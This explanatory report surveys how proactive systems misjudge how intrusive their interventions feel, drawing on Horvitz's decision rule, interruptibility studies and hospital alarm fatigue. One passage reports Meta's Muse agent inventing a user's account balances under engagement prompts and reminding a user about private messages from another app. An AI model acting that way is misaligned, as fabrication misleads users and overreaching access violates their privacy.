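# How AI systems misjudge how intrusive their interventions feel

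## What intrusiveness is and what it means to misjudge it

Intrusiveness is how much a person feels that something a system does unasked, such as an alert, a reminder or a comment, is an unwelcome entry into their attention, space or affairs. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes a team chat at a large technology company in which somebody asked a colleague how a poster was coming along, and an AI agent posted a link to the file, which was in the team's folder. The colleague had not wanted anyone to see the poster yet because it was not ready. People who build or install such systems have to guess how the systems' actions will feel to the people they affect, and they can guess wrong.

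In this report, an intervention is anything a system does to or for a person unasked, such as an alarm, alert, reminder, question, comment, message or act of monitoring. A proactive agent is an AI system that can act or speak without a request. The recipient is the person whom the system interrupts, alerts, questions or watches. The designer is whoever decides when and how the system intervenes, including the engineer who writes the software, the hospital that buys it, or the daughter who puts a motion sensor in her father's kitchen. Felt burden is how bad an intervention is for the recipient, by the recipient's own account.

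The words "by the recipient's own account" exclude measures such as how many seconds a reminder took or whether the recipient swiped it away, because neither shows how bad the reminder felt. Self-reports are imperfect, since people forget, are polite, or get used to things. But they are the most direct evidence available, and any substitute is only as good as its agreement with them. An intervention can also feel very intrusive and still be justified, as when a smoke alarm wakes someone at three in the morning because there is a fire.

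### What the cost consists of

The most familiar way an intervention intrudes is by taking attention. An alert pulls the recipient away from something, and the more absorbed they were in it, the more they lose. Interventions also take time, because reading a message, correcting it or undoing what the system did can be slow even when the interruption itself was slight.

An intervention intrudes on privacy when the system reads, infers or passes on something that the recipient did not mean it to. Muse, the AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, reminded one Meta employee on her own phone to answer a message her sister had sent over the encrypted service Signal. She did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) quotes an internal post in which she called the reminder "an extreme privacy violation".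 Her complaint stands even though the reminder can only have taken a few seconds to read and may even have been useful.

Standing, meaning how competent and independent a person looks to others and to themselves, is easier to overlook. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 working adults in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked for help, others that help came uninvited, and the helper was either a colleague or ChatGPT. In the uninvited ChatGPT version, a message popped up offering to work on ideas if the person uploaded the data. Uninvited help produced more self-threat, a challenge to one's sense of being good at what one does, and people who felt more self-threat were less willing to accept the help. A second experiment, with 571 people, separated help that the AI offered from help that it delivered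 without asking. Both forms raised self-threat above the level for requested help and did not differ significantly from each other, although Harari and Amir had thought an offer might be less threatening because it leaves the recipient a choice.

That result is a reason to doubt that asking first hardly bothers people. But the participants were imagining a pop-up rather than dealing with one during their own work, so their answers are closer to predictions of how much it would bother them than to reports of how much it did.

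Control, the last item, is the recipient's say over what happens next. Uninvited help changes who starts an action and how much discretion the person keeps. Harari and Amir treat this change as a pathway that may operate alongside self-threat. A person can lose control without losing face, as when a program rearranges their calendar correctly and nobody else knows.

More burdensome interventions usually feel more intrusive, but not always. A long questionnaire from a service the recipient likes may not feel intrusive, even if it takes an evening to fill in. A camera in the bathroom does feel intrusive, though it takes none of the recipient's time.

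### The rule for acting unasked

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that software should step in only when doing so has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. He illustrated this rule with LookOut, a program that read the email a person had just opened, estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

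Horvitz works with four outcomes. The person either wants the help or does not, and in each case the system either acts or stays out of the way. Each outcome gets a utility, but the decision turns on just two differences between them. Let B be what the person gains from help they want, compared with getting none. Let C be what they lose from help they do not want, compared with peace and quiet. (B is a net figure: even a welcome reminder interrupts, and that comes off before anyone writes B down.) If the person wants the help with probability p, then acting beats doing nothing by

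pB − (1 − p)C,

which is positive whenever p is greater than C/(B + C). Only the ratio of C to B matters, so the units are a matter of taste.

Suppose B is 4 and the designer assumes that C, the burden of an unwanted intervention, is 1. The threshold is then 1/5, or 0.2, and the system acts whenever it estimates that p, the chance that the person wants help, is above 0.2. If C is actually 4 for this recipient, the threshold should have been 4/8, or 0.5, and every intervention with p between 0.2 and 0.5 is a mistake. At p = 0.3, for instance, the designer calculates an expected gain of 0.5, but the expected value for the recipient is −1.6.

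The system's own records will not show the mistake. At p = 0.3, the forecast is that seven in ten of these interventions will be unwanted, and seven in ten recipients dismiss them. Because the forecast was right, the model appears to the designer to work as intended. The error is in C, which dismissal counts do not measure.

If the values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the system would act on 80 percent of occasions, and three in eight of its interventions would fall in the bad range. Real values will not be spread evenly, so this is only a rough estimate, but an error in a single number could still spoil a sizeable share of interventions.

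Horvitz let C vary with the situation. It is higher when the user is deep in another task and lower on a large screen, where a stray calendar window covers less of what the user was looking at. A user in a hurry may lose more when help fails to come, which raises B and lowers the threshold. LookOut could also ask before acting. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, and a question before a wanted action is usually worth less than just doing it, so asking is best at intermediate values of p. Suppose B and C are both 4, and a question is worth 3 when the person wants the help and −0.5 when they do not. Asking is then the best choice for p between about 0.14 and 0.78. If the needless question is really worth −2, the range shrinks to between 0.4 and about 0.67. A designer who adds the option to ask therefore has to estimate how much a needless question bothers the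 user, as well as how much an unwanted action does.

LookOut estimated p with a text classifier that Horvitz's team first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The program then kept learning by watching its user handle email. The utilities came as defaults, but users could replace them or set the thresholds directly. This arrangement is attractive because it lets the person being interrupted judge how much an interruption bothers them. However, it relies on people opening the settings, and the program uses the designer's guess for anyone who never does.

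Horvitz notes that a designer who picks a threshold without considering the harm of unwanted interventions has still assumed something about it. Under the formula, a threshold of t implies that C is t/(1 − t) times B. A system that acts at any probability above 0.05 therefore behaves as though an unwanted intervention were one nineteenth as bad as a wanted one is good. We can sometimes infer the assumed harm from what a system does, even if nobody wrote it down, but only loosely, because B is usually a guess too.

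Researchers still use the rule, but they examine its cost term less carefully than they once did. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of when always-on assistants should intervene, organizes the field around the same comparison of expected benefit with expected cost. According to An, research on interruption from 1999 to 2017 formalized the cost rigorously but had no system that could do much for anyone. The proactive agents of 2024 to 2026 can do a great deal, but work on them covers the cost only in fragments, such as false alarms, mental load, breaches of social norms, or computing power. Computing power is an expense for the designer that the user doesn't feel.

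### Three faults behind the same message

If B and C are both 4 for a recipient, the threshold is 0.5. When the probability that they want help is 0.3, the system should therefore stay silent, but at least three things could lead it to speak up anyway.

It may misjudge the wish, putting the probability at 0.6. It may get the probability right but misjudge the cost, putting C at 1, which lowers the threshold to 0.2. Or both estimates may be right, but the designer may give the cost only a quarter of its weight because someone else bears it. With C at 4, this also lowers the threshold to 0.2. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. The recipient gets the same message in all three cases and can't tell from it which fault was responsible.

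The faults need different remedies, so it is useful to tell them apart. Errors about whether people want help can be found by comparing the predicted probabilities with how often people did want it. Finding errors about the burden of an intervention requires an explicit estimate of that burden and a report from the recipient to compare it with. If both estimates are accurate and the intrusive interventions continue, the problem is probably in how the system weighs them. Training on recipients' ratings won't fix that, because the estimate of the burden is already right.

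Muse shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a company failed to foresee that a message would feel intrusive, or foresaw it and gave it too little weight. One Meta employee was chatting with Muse about weather and tides for fishing when it added what it presented as the balances of his bank and brokerage accounts. Ma reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team explained internally that the agent appeared to be making things up because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, and conceded that the inventions leaned toward "the most uncomfortable topics". Such prompts serve Meta at least as directly as they serve the user, which suggests the second explanation. But the episode is equally consistent with a team that never imagined how such a message would feel. Only the recipients' side is on record, so Meta's expectations have to be inferred. Meta replied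 that employee testing exists to produce this sort of feedback, and that employees use different versions of Muse from the public's.

The rule also has a gap when an intervention affects more than one person. Horvitz wrote for one user at one computer, who got both the benefit and the burden. In a group chat, or a household with a sensor in it, one person may get the benefit while another bears the burden. Subtracting one person's burden from another's benefit then requires deciding how much each person's interests count, which can't be settled by estimating the benefit and burden more accurately.

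### Which way the error runs

The signed error of an estimate is the estimated rating of how bad an intervention feels minus the rating its recipient reports. If a designer expects a reminder to score 2 on a seven-point scale of badness and the recipient gives it 5, the signed error is −3. A negative error means the designer underestimated how bad the reminder would feel, and a positive error means they overestimated it.

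A system is calibrated if its estimates match recipients' average reports at each level of the scale. For example, the interventions it estimates at 4 should receive an average rating of 4. An average signed error of zero is a weaker condition, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a system estimates half its interventions at 2 and half at 6, but recipients rate them all 4, its average error is zero even though every estimate is wrong. Good calibration also doesn't show whether a system can tell a mild intervention from a highly intrusive one, which requires other measures.

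Systems can also overestimate intrusiveness, though underestimation gets most of the publicity. If the numbers in the earlier example are swapped, the designer assumes a C of 4 when the recipient's is really 1. At p = 0.4 the system stays silent, and the recipient misses an intervention with an expected value of 1. They will not complain, because they never learn of it. Designers can therefore learn from complaints that they set C too low in some cases, but complaints are nearly useless for finding cases where they set it too high.

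A single estimate can be too low for one recipient and too high for another. Private feedback from the workplace agent that Qadri and colleagues studied impressed some employees and unsettled others. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes being amazed almost daily by unasked messages from the new assistants, including reminders to reply to something before a deadline. The Meta employee called a similar intervention a privacy violation. A likely difference is that Siegler knew what the assistants could read, while the employee said she did not. If so, an estimate based only on a message's content will miss what separates the two cases.

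### Proactive assistants in late 2026

Until recently, general-purpose assistants that wrote to people first were mostly research projects or demonstrations, but they are now mass-market products. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises an agent that "proactively helps" and can make suggestions unprompted, built for billions of people and free for most of what they need. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October 21 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) ranks Muse among the fastest-growing apps on record. OpenAI responded on September 29 with dots, agents that keep working in the background and contact the user when they need attention or more detail, offered first to paying professional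 and business customers (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). Anthropic has since entered the market with Duet.

Siegler thinks these products will succeed where earlier assistants failed because they contact people unasked. People try one task, run out of ideas and drift away, and a well-aimed message brings them back. If that is right, companies have a commercial reason to set a low threshold for sending messages. Siegler also expects people to turn off an assistant that pesters them or seems creepy. The designer then bears some of the consequences of annoying people, but only when they are annoyed enough to quit, since someone who is mildly annoyed five times a day and keeps the app still counts as an active user.

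## How well people and early software judged when office workers could be interrupted

Someone who glances through an office door before knocking makes the same kind of estimate as a system that decides whether to send an alert. In the early 2000s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measured how well people make it. *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues, 2003) started from the premise that a person seeking attention can normally tell quickly how interruptible somebody is. A longer article with the same title (Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, 2005) compared such judgments with the office workers' own reports, and the judgments were rather inaccurate.

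### Forty observers and four administrators

The team put a camera and a microphone in the offices of four senior administrators at the university. All four took walk-in requests and rarely shut their doors. The team recorded for at least 14 working days in each office, 602 hours in total. About twice an hour, at random moments, a computer prompted the administrator to rate their interruptibility from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible), either aloud or by holding up fingers. The administrators were present for 672 of these prompts, and 32 percent of the ratings were 5s. They gave some 5s calmly and others curtly, while visibly agitated, so the same rating probably covered quite different levels of annoyance.

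Forty paid observers, mostly students who didn't know the administrators, then watched clips of the 15 or 30 seconds before a prompt and guessed the administrator's rating. They were told to imagine walking into the office and judging how interruptible the person was before deciding whether to interrupt. Each observer made 60 guesses, and 30.7 percent of all guesses matched the administrator's own rating. Guessing 5 every time would have matched 29.4 percent, and the difference is not statistically significant.

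In 50.5 percent of the guesses, the observer judged the administrator more interruptible than the administrator had reported, and in only 18.7 percent less interruptible. Higher numbers on this scale mean worse moments to interrupt, so the average signed error was negative.

Part of the imbalance comes from the scale, though. The administrator's most common answer was 5, the top of the scale, so any wrong guess in those cases was too low. Random guesses on the five-point scale would have been too low nearly half the time and too high about a third of the time. The observers guessed too high much less often than that, so their tendency to guess too low seems real, but it is smaller than it appears from the raw counts.

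Fogarty and colleagues suspect the bias comes from self-interest, since a person who wants to interrupt may prefer to see the other as available. They did not test this, but suggested telling observers to act as an assistant who controls access to the administrator and seeing whether the bias disappears or reverses. The bias could also arise because much of what makes an interruption bad, such as a report due at noon, does not show up in 15 seconds of video.

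The observers were generally confident in their judgments, but the most confident were no more accurate than the others. Doubling the length of the clip did not improve accuracy either. The observers did somewhat better when they only had to judge whether the rating was 5 or below 5. They were right 76.9 percent of the time, compared with the 70.6 percent they would have scored by always answering "below 5".

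Fogarty and colleagues point out that people rarely act on a first impression alone. A visitor looks in, sees the other person avoid eye contact or carry on working, and backs away. Poor initial estimates may therefore do less harm between colleagues than in software that opens a window in the middle of the screen as soon as its estimate passes a threshold.

### The closed door

The administrators' doors were open 98.6 percent of the time they were in, so the observers could rarely use a closed door as a cue. Fogarty and colleagues thought this probably made the administrators harder to judge. A later study gives some reason to doubt that closed doors would have helped. In *Biases in Human Estimation of Interruptibility* (2007), Avrahami, Fogarty and Hudson again compared workers' own reports with estimates from people who saw and heard recordings of them. A closed office door significantly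 affected the observers' estimates but had no effect on the workers' reports of their own interruptibility.

People shut their doors for many reasons, including noise in the corridor. An observer who takes every closed door as a request for quiet will be too cautious with some people, and may also be too quick to interrupt someone who is concentrating hard with the door open. Software could make both mistakes when it relies on signals such as a blocked-out hour in a calendar.

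### What a microphone can tell

Fogarty and colleagues also wanted to know whether sensors could replace the observers. Before building any, they had people go through the recordings and note 24 things that a sensor might detect, such as whether anybody was talking, whether the phone was in use and whether a guest was sitting down. They then used standard machine-learning methods to predict the ratings from these notes. The best model was a decision tree, which works through a series of simple questions. It distinguished 5s from lower ratings with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for always answering "lower". Using only whether anybody in the room was talking gave 75.9 percent. On the full five-point scale, another decision tree scored 51.5 percent, well above the observers' 30.7 percent.

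The comparison is unfair to the observers. Each model learned from nine tenths of the administrators' ratings before the researchers tested it on the rest, whereas the observers never found out whether any of their guesses were right. An observer who was repeatedly told that the correct rating was a 5 would presumably have started guessing higher. The sensor models show that software can learn to predict the ratings, but not that it can judge when office workers are interruptible better than a person with the same practice.

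The researchers also assigned a quarter of the 5s themselves. They recorded a 5 on the 54 occasions when the administrator heard the prompt but did not answer within 30 seconds, in the vast majority of cases because of a phone call or a guest. This is sensible, since a person who ignores a question probably does not want to be interrupted. But it builds a link between talking and the top rating into the data, which makes a talk detector look better than it otherwise might.

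The notes about talking came from people who could see as well as hear. When the team replaced those notes with the output of software that detected sound through a real microphone, over the noise of a computer fan, the best model was 76.9 percent accurate, the same as the observers. Its only other inputs were the time of day and notes on the phone, keyboard and mouse. In *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, Fogarty, Hudson and Lai (2004) then studied real sensors in the offices of ten people with a wider variety of jobs, and the results supported the earlier ones.

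Talking shows that somebody is busy with other people, but silence is harder to interpret, because a person concentrating on a difficult paragraph is about as quiet as one staring out of the window. Fogarty, Ko and colleagues (2005) acknowledged in *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* that work on these models had mostly reported results about social engagement.

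### Putting a price on an interruption

Interruptibility is closely related to how burdensome an interruption feels, but the two can differ. A bored person may be highly interruptible and still resent a pointless alert. Researchers at Microsoft tried to measure the burden more directly by asking people what they would pay to avoid an interruption.

Microsoft had already built software that estimated whether people needed help. According to Fogarty and colleagues, its 1998 Lumière prototype inferred a person's task from mouse and keyboard activity and offered assistance accordingly. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) turned to how disruptive an interruption would be.

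Participants worked in their offices while a camera filmed over their shoulders and a program logged their computer activity. Afterward they watched the video and marked the points at which the cost of interrupting them would have changed from low to medium or high. They could then assign a dollar amount to each of the three levels, separately for each kind of interruption. For instance, a participant might pay more to avoid a phone call than a silent alert, and more to avoid either when the cost level was high.

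From the log and the labels, the software built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the logged events and the participant's labels depend on each other. The inputs included the program in use, typing and clicking, how the person switched between programs, and meetings in the calendar. A microphone added signs of conversation, and a camera tracked whether the person was looking at the screen. For any moment the model gave a probability for each cost level, and the expected cost was

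p(low) × price(low) + p(medium) × price(medium) + p(high) × price(high).

Suppose a person would pay nothing to avoid a phone call at the low level, 50 cents at the medium level and 2 dollars at the high level. If the model's probabilities for these levels are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected cost of the call is 1.15 dollars. A system can weigh this cost against the value of the message if someone has also assigned the message a dollar value. It can also choose a gentler way to deliver the message. In an example from a related Microsoft system, a small alert with a chime had a higher expected cost than a full-size alert without one.

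Horvitz and Apacible report a model's accuracy for two people, each with five hours of recordings. The model correctly identified the level of disruption an interruption would cause 73 percent of the time for the first person and 64 percent for the second. Always guessing the most common level would have been right 53 and 37 percent of the time, respectively. Using the calendar alone did no better than that baseline for the first person and seven percentage points better for the second.

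These results probably overstate the software's accuracy. The software cut each recording into two-second slices and set aside a random 15 percent of them for testing. The first person's cost level changed only about once every minute and a half, so most test slices were close in time to training slices with the same label and similar on-screen activity. Recordings from a different day would have been a harder test.

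Each person's model worked poorly for the other. The first person's model was right 28 percent of the time for the second person, and the second person's model was right 32 percent of the time for the first, both worse than the baseline. A combined model, trained on data from these two and a third person, was right 55 percent of the time for the first person, barely above the baseline, and 66 percent for the second, slightly better than that person's own model. Two people are too few to show how much office workers in general differ, but the result suggests that an alert may annoy other people even if it doesn't annoy the designer who tested it.

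The dollar amounts are the weakest part of the method. The model predicted a cost level, and the software then looked up the price that the participant had set for that level, so the accuracy figures don't measure whether the prices were right. Participants never paid these prices, and Horvitz and Apacible did not check whether an interruption priced at 2 dollars felt worse when it happened than one priced at 50 cents. Prices also make it hard to compare people, because a well-paid person can name a higher figure for the same annoyance.

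### BusyBody

Labeling video after the fact depends on memory and takes time. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) describes a program that instead prompted people to report whether they were busy while they worked. The program played a gentle harp strum and opened a small window with two main buttons, Busy and Not Busy. The window closed if the person ignored it for 60 seconds. Users could limit the number of prompts per hour and pause the program. The researchers suggested that users consider themselves "busy" if they would rather have messages held for the moment, even ones that might be important to them.

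BusyBody used inputs similar to the earlier system's, but added the time of day and the user's location and dropped the camera. For one participant, a program manager, the most informative input was the number of different windows visited in the previous five minutes. Putting a price on interruptions was now optional. One participant set the cost of an interruption at a dollar when busy and nothing when free, so an alert sent when there was a 30 percent chance of being busy had an expected cost of 30 cents.

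After several weeks, the models for four Microsoft employees were between 70 and 87 percent accurate on answers held back for testing. Horvitz and colleagues give no baseline, so it is hard to tell how good this is. A model that always predicted "busy" would be 85 percent accurate for anyone who is busy 85 percent of the time. As in Pittsburgh, the researchers filled in some of the answers. They counted an ignored question as "busy" if the person was using the computer or talking, and the model based its predictions partly on signs of those same activities.

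BusyBody collected data on the burden of interruptions by interrupting people with questions. In interviews afterward, participants called the questions somewhat annoying, although they still seemed friendly toward the program. The accuracy figures don't include the burden of these questions or show whether the program more often mistook busy people for free ones or free people for busy ones.

### When people hold back too much

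The observers in Pittsburgh tended to think an interruption would be fine. In other situations, people are too reluctant to speak up. *"Just Letting You Know …" Underestimating Others' Desire for Constructive Feedback* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study in which a survey administrator had food or lipstick on their face, and only 2.6 percent of people mentioned it.

Abi-Esber and colleagues then ran five experiments with 1,984 participants. People consistently underestimated how much others wanted constructive feedback, whether they were judging imagined scenarios, remembering real occasions or giving feedback to a friend on the spot. In the last experiment, a public-speaking contest with money at stake, people again underestimated the desire for feedback, and speakers whose partners gave them less of it improved less.

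The fourth experiment tried two ways of correcting the mistake. Some participants considered the situation from the recipient's side. Others imagined that somebody else would give the feedback, so that their own awkwardness mattered less. Both groups were better at recognizing that others wanted feedback than participants who did neither exercise, and those who considered the recipient's side did best.

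All the experiments concerned problems that the recipient did not know about, could fix and would benefit from fixing. That is a reasonable way to study useful feedback, but these are the cases in which feedback is most likely to be welcome. The results do not apply to repeated reminders about a meeting the recipient already remembers.

People mainly underestimated how much recipients valued the feedback, so they misjudged the intervention's benefit more than its burden. That means this error also isn't quite the Pittsburgh error in reverse. A person can underestimate both benefit and burden, and someone who estimates each at half its true size will still make the right decision, because only the ratio matters. Earlier experiments by Levine and Cohen (2018), which Abi-Esber and colleagues summarize, are better evidence that people overestimate the burden itself, because participants expected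 others to react more negatively to honesty than they actually did.

People deciding whether to intervene therefore sometimes underestimate how bad it will feel and sometimes overestimate it. The direction seems to depend on what they would have to do and what they want. The observers, who imagined an interruption they might want to make, erred toward making it, while people who faced an awkward conversation erred toward avoiding it. Both errors are convenient for the person making the estimate, which fits the suspicion about self-interest, although tests of that explanation are limited.

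Software designers may be more prone than colleagues to underestimate the burden of an interruption. They are not in the room when an alert goes off, so embarrassment does little to restrain them, and they usually have a reason to want people to see it. But no designers took part in these experiments, so whether they tend to underestimate or overestimate the burden has to be measured separately.

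### Asking instead of imagining

Considering the other person's side helped people who were thinking about feedback, but it is a less reliable way to find out what a particular person thinks. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (Damen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Eyal and colleagues (2018) in which married couples predicted each other's attitudes. Those who talked about the attitudes first predicted them more accurately than those who imagined themselves in their partner's position. But they were no more confident, so they did not seem to notice that their method was better.

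These findings are compatible with the feedback experiments. If most people underestimate how much others want feedback, an exercise that raises their guesses will bring the average closer to the truth, but it will not help them identify which of two colleagues wants feedback.

Damen and colleagues examined whether people ask when they are free to, and whether asking helps. In their first study, 46 people predicted how happy a chat partner would be with various divisions of an imaginary sum of money. The chat window was open beside the questions throughout, but only 12 people used it to ask about the partner's feelings. Those 12 were no more accurate than the others. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.77 for people who didn't ask, a difference well within chance. Most people can guess how someone feels about getting three dollars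 out of ten, so there may have been little to learn by asking. The partner was also following a script, and the predictions were scored against averages from 26 other people.

People who asked did make better predictions in the other two studies, where they had to guess what somebody thought products cost or what that person's attitudes were on a wide range of topics. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of the advantage may have arisen because more careful people were more likely to ask. The experiment with couples is better evidence of whether asking itself helps, because the researchers told each couple which method to use.

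Only 23 percent of people asked thoroughly in the study of prices, and only 12.5 percent did in the study of attitudes. One reason was that people who feel sure of their guess see less need to check it, and the Pittsburgh observers had felt sure of theirs. Damen and colleagues also told participants that asking is the best strategy, but that did not make them ask more.

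## Hospital alarms and on-screen alerts

Microsoft's programs estimated whether an office worker was busy before deciding to interrupt, but a hospital monitor sounds whenever a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the nurse is doing. Researchers have counted hospital alarms in great detail but have paid less attention to how they feel to the people who have to answer them.

### How a bedside monitor works

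A bedside monitor tracks signals such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Each signal has an upper and a lower limit, and an alarm goes off when a measurement stays outside them for a few seconds. Separate software looks for abnormal heart rhythms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, studied five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, where a heart rate above 130 beats per minute triggered two beeps. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the alarm for the irregular rhythm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

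Designers usually set alarm limits so that monitors miss very few emergencies. Because emergencies are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor will then produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a patient 1,000 times, and something is wrong in 10 of those checks. If it detects 95 percent of the real events and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the other 990 checks, it produces 9.5 true alarms and 49.5 false ones, so about 84 percent of its alarms are false.

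Detecting every real event would hardly change this, since 83 percent of the alarms would still be false. Reducing the false-positive rate from 5 to 1 percent would help much more, since only about half of the alarms would then be false. If the hospital moves the original monitor to a ward where real events are a tenth as common, 98 percent of its alarms will be false, even though the monitor works exactly as before.

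A patient in intensive care is also monitored against many limits, each of which can set off an alarm. With ten limits, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm at any check is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. For a nurse with two such patients, it is 64 percent. Real errors are not independent. For example, a patient brushing their teeth can disturb both the heart and breathing signals. Still, an engineer testing one device may reasonably find its false-alarm rate acceptable, while the nurse has to deal with the alarms from every device.

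### A month of alarms

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in the five units during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or one every four minutes if they were evenly spaced.

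Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8 percent of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced an unusually weak signal in some recordings, accounted for 5,725 of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of these false alarms seem to have been avoidable. The monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity from seven angles, known as leads. During 91 percent of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed a heartbeat. The software could have detected it by using all seven leads, so catching real emergencies did not require these false alarms.

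### False alarms and unimportant ones

Articles often state that 72 to 99 percent of hospital alarms are false, but both the numbers and their meaning vary between articles. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, give 74 to 99 percent as the share of alarms that required no attention or clinical intervention. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives 85 to 99 percent for alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant". *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 86 to 99.5 percent and describes them all as false.

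Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, cite older studies for figures of this kind. They report that over 90 percent of alarms in children's intensive care were not relevant to the patient's safety (Lawless, 1994; Tsien and Fackler, 1997), as were over 70 percent in adult intensive care (Chambrin and colleagues, 1999; Görges and colleagues, 2009). A range such as 72 to 99 percent therefore combines different patients, equipment and definitions, and is not a margin of error around a single number.

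A hospital alarm is non-actionable if it calls for no clinical response, either because it is false or because it is true but unimportant. Bonafide and colleagues measured accuracy and importance separately in a children's hospital. In intensive care, 75.6 percent of alarms correctly described the child's condition, but only 12.9 percent were actionable, meaning that they led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. On a general ward, 38.9 percent were accurate and only 1.0 percent were actionable.

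Calling all non-actionable alarms false makes the sensors look much worse than they are. It also suggests the wrong remedy for that intensive care unit, because even perfect sensors would have left its nurses with many accurate alarms that required no action.

### Slower responses

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond to alarms slowly, or not at all, after hearing many that did not matter. Drew and colleagues describe a death in 2010 at a prestigious American hospital. Several low heart rate alarms sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

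Bonafide and colleagues examined whether nurses respond more slowly after more non-actionable alarms. They put up to six cameras in patients' rooms and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, for a total of 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the estimates were 7.7 and 15.6 minutes.

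In the raw data from the ward, the median response took 8.3 minutes after 80 or more non-actionable alarms, slightly less than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But a quarter of the responses in the high-alarm group took more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the low-alarm group. So the nurses left some alarms for a very long time rather than answering every alarm more slowly.

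This may not be fatigue in the ordinary sense, because a nurse who has already checked a child four times for nothing has some reason to expect the same from the fifth alarm. Busy nurses may also have less time to respond, and their patients may set off more alarms. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were.

A larger 2017 video study by Bonafide and colleagues suggests that nurses are good at guessing which alarms matter. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children over 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Yet nurses responded to the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response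 Times to Bedside Alarms?* They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms.

Nurses also became slightly slower with every hour of their shift, which looks more like tiredness than judgment, though both probably play a part. One wrong guess by a nurse may kill a patient, and fifty actionable alarms are too few to show how often guesses go badly wrong.

Response times matter for patients, but they do not measure how burdensome nurses find alarms, because a nurse can hurry to every alarm and hate it, or calmly ignore most of them.

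### What nurses report

In early 2024, Hohenwallner and colleagues surveyed 70 nurses online from five intensive care units at a university hospital in Munich. On a nine-item alarm fatigue questionnaire scored from 0 to 36, the nurses averaged 17.7, which the researchers describe as moderate to high. When the nurses rated their own alarm fatigue from 0 to 100 percent, the average was 47, but individual answers covered the entire range.

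About two thirds of the nurses said alarms were too frequent on their ward. Thirty-seven percent said that too many alarms gave them physical symptoms such as headaches, nervousness and poor sleep, while 47 percent disagreed.

The total score only partly measures how bad alarms feel. Five of the nine items concern effects on the nurse, such as poorer concentration or interrupted work. The other four concern how the ward manages alarms, and one of these, about a lack of regularly updated instructions, contributed most to the average score. A nurse who tolerates noise well but has a disorganized manager could therefore get a fairly high score.

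Interviews give a better idea of what the burden consists of. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about alarms with 27 intensive care nurses from three hospitals in southwest China. One nurse got "really annoyed whenever the alarm goes off". Another stayed away from supermarkets and bars after work because of the noise. A third often had headaches after work and said many colleagues took medication, such as the sedative alprazolam, to fall asleep.

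Some nurses became numb instead of irritable. This makes the burden harder to measure by self-report, because a person who has stopped noticing alarms may give them a mild rating. But a mild rating can also be accurate. Several nurses said alarms had frightened them when they were new to intensive care, and that the pressure eased once they could tell what an alarm meant. The Munich survey found no significant difference between nurses with more and less than a year's experience, but only six of the less experienced nurses had completed all nine items.

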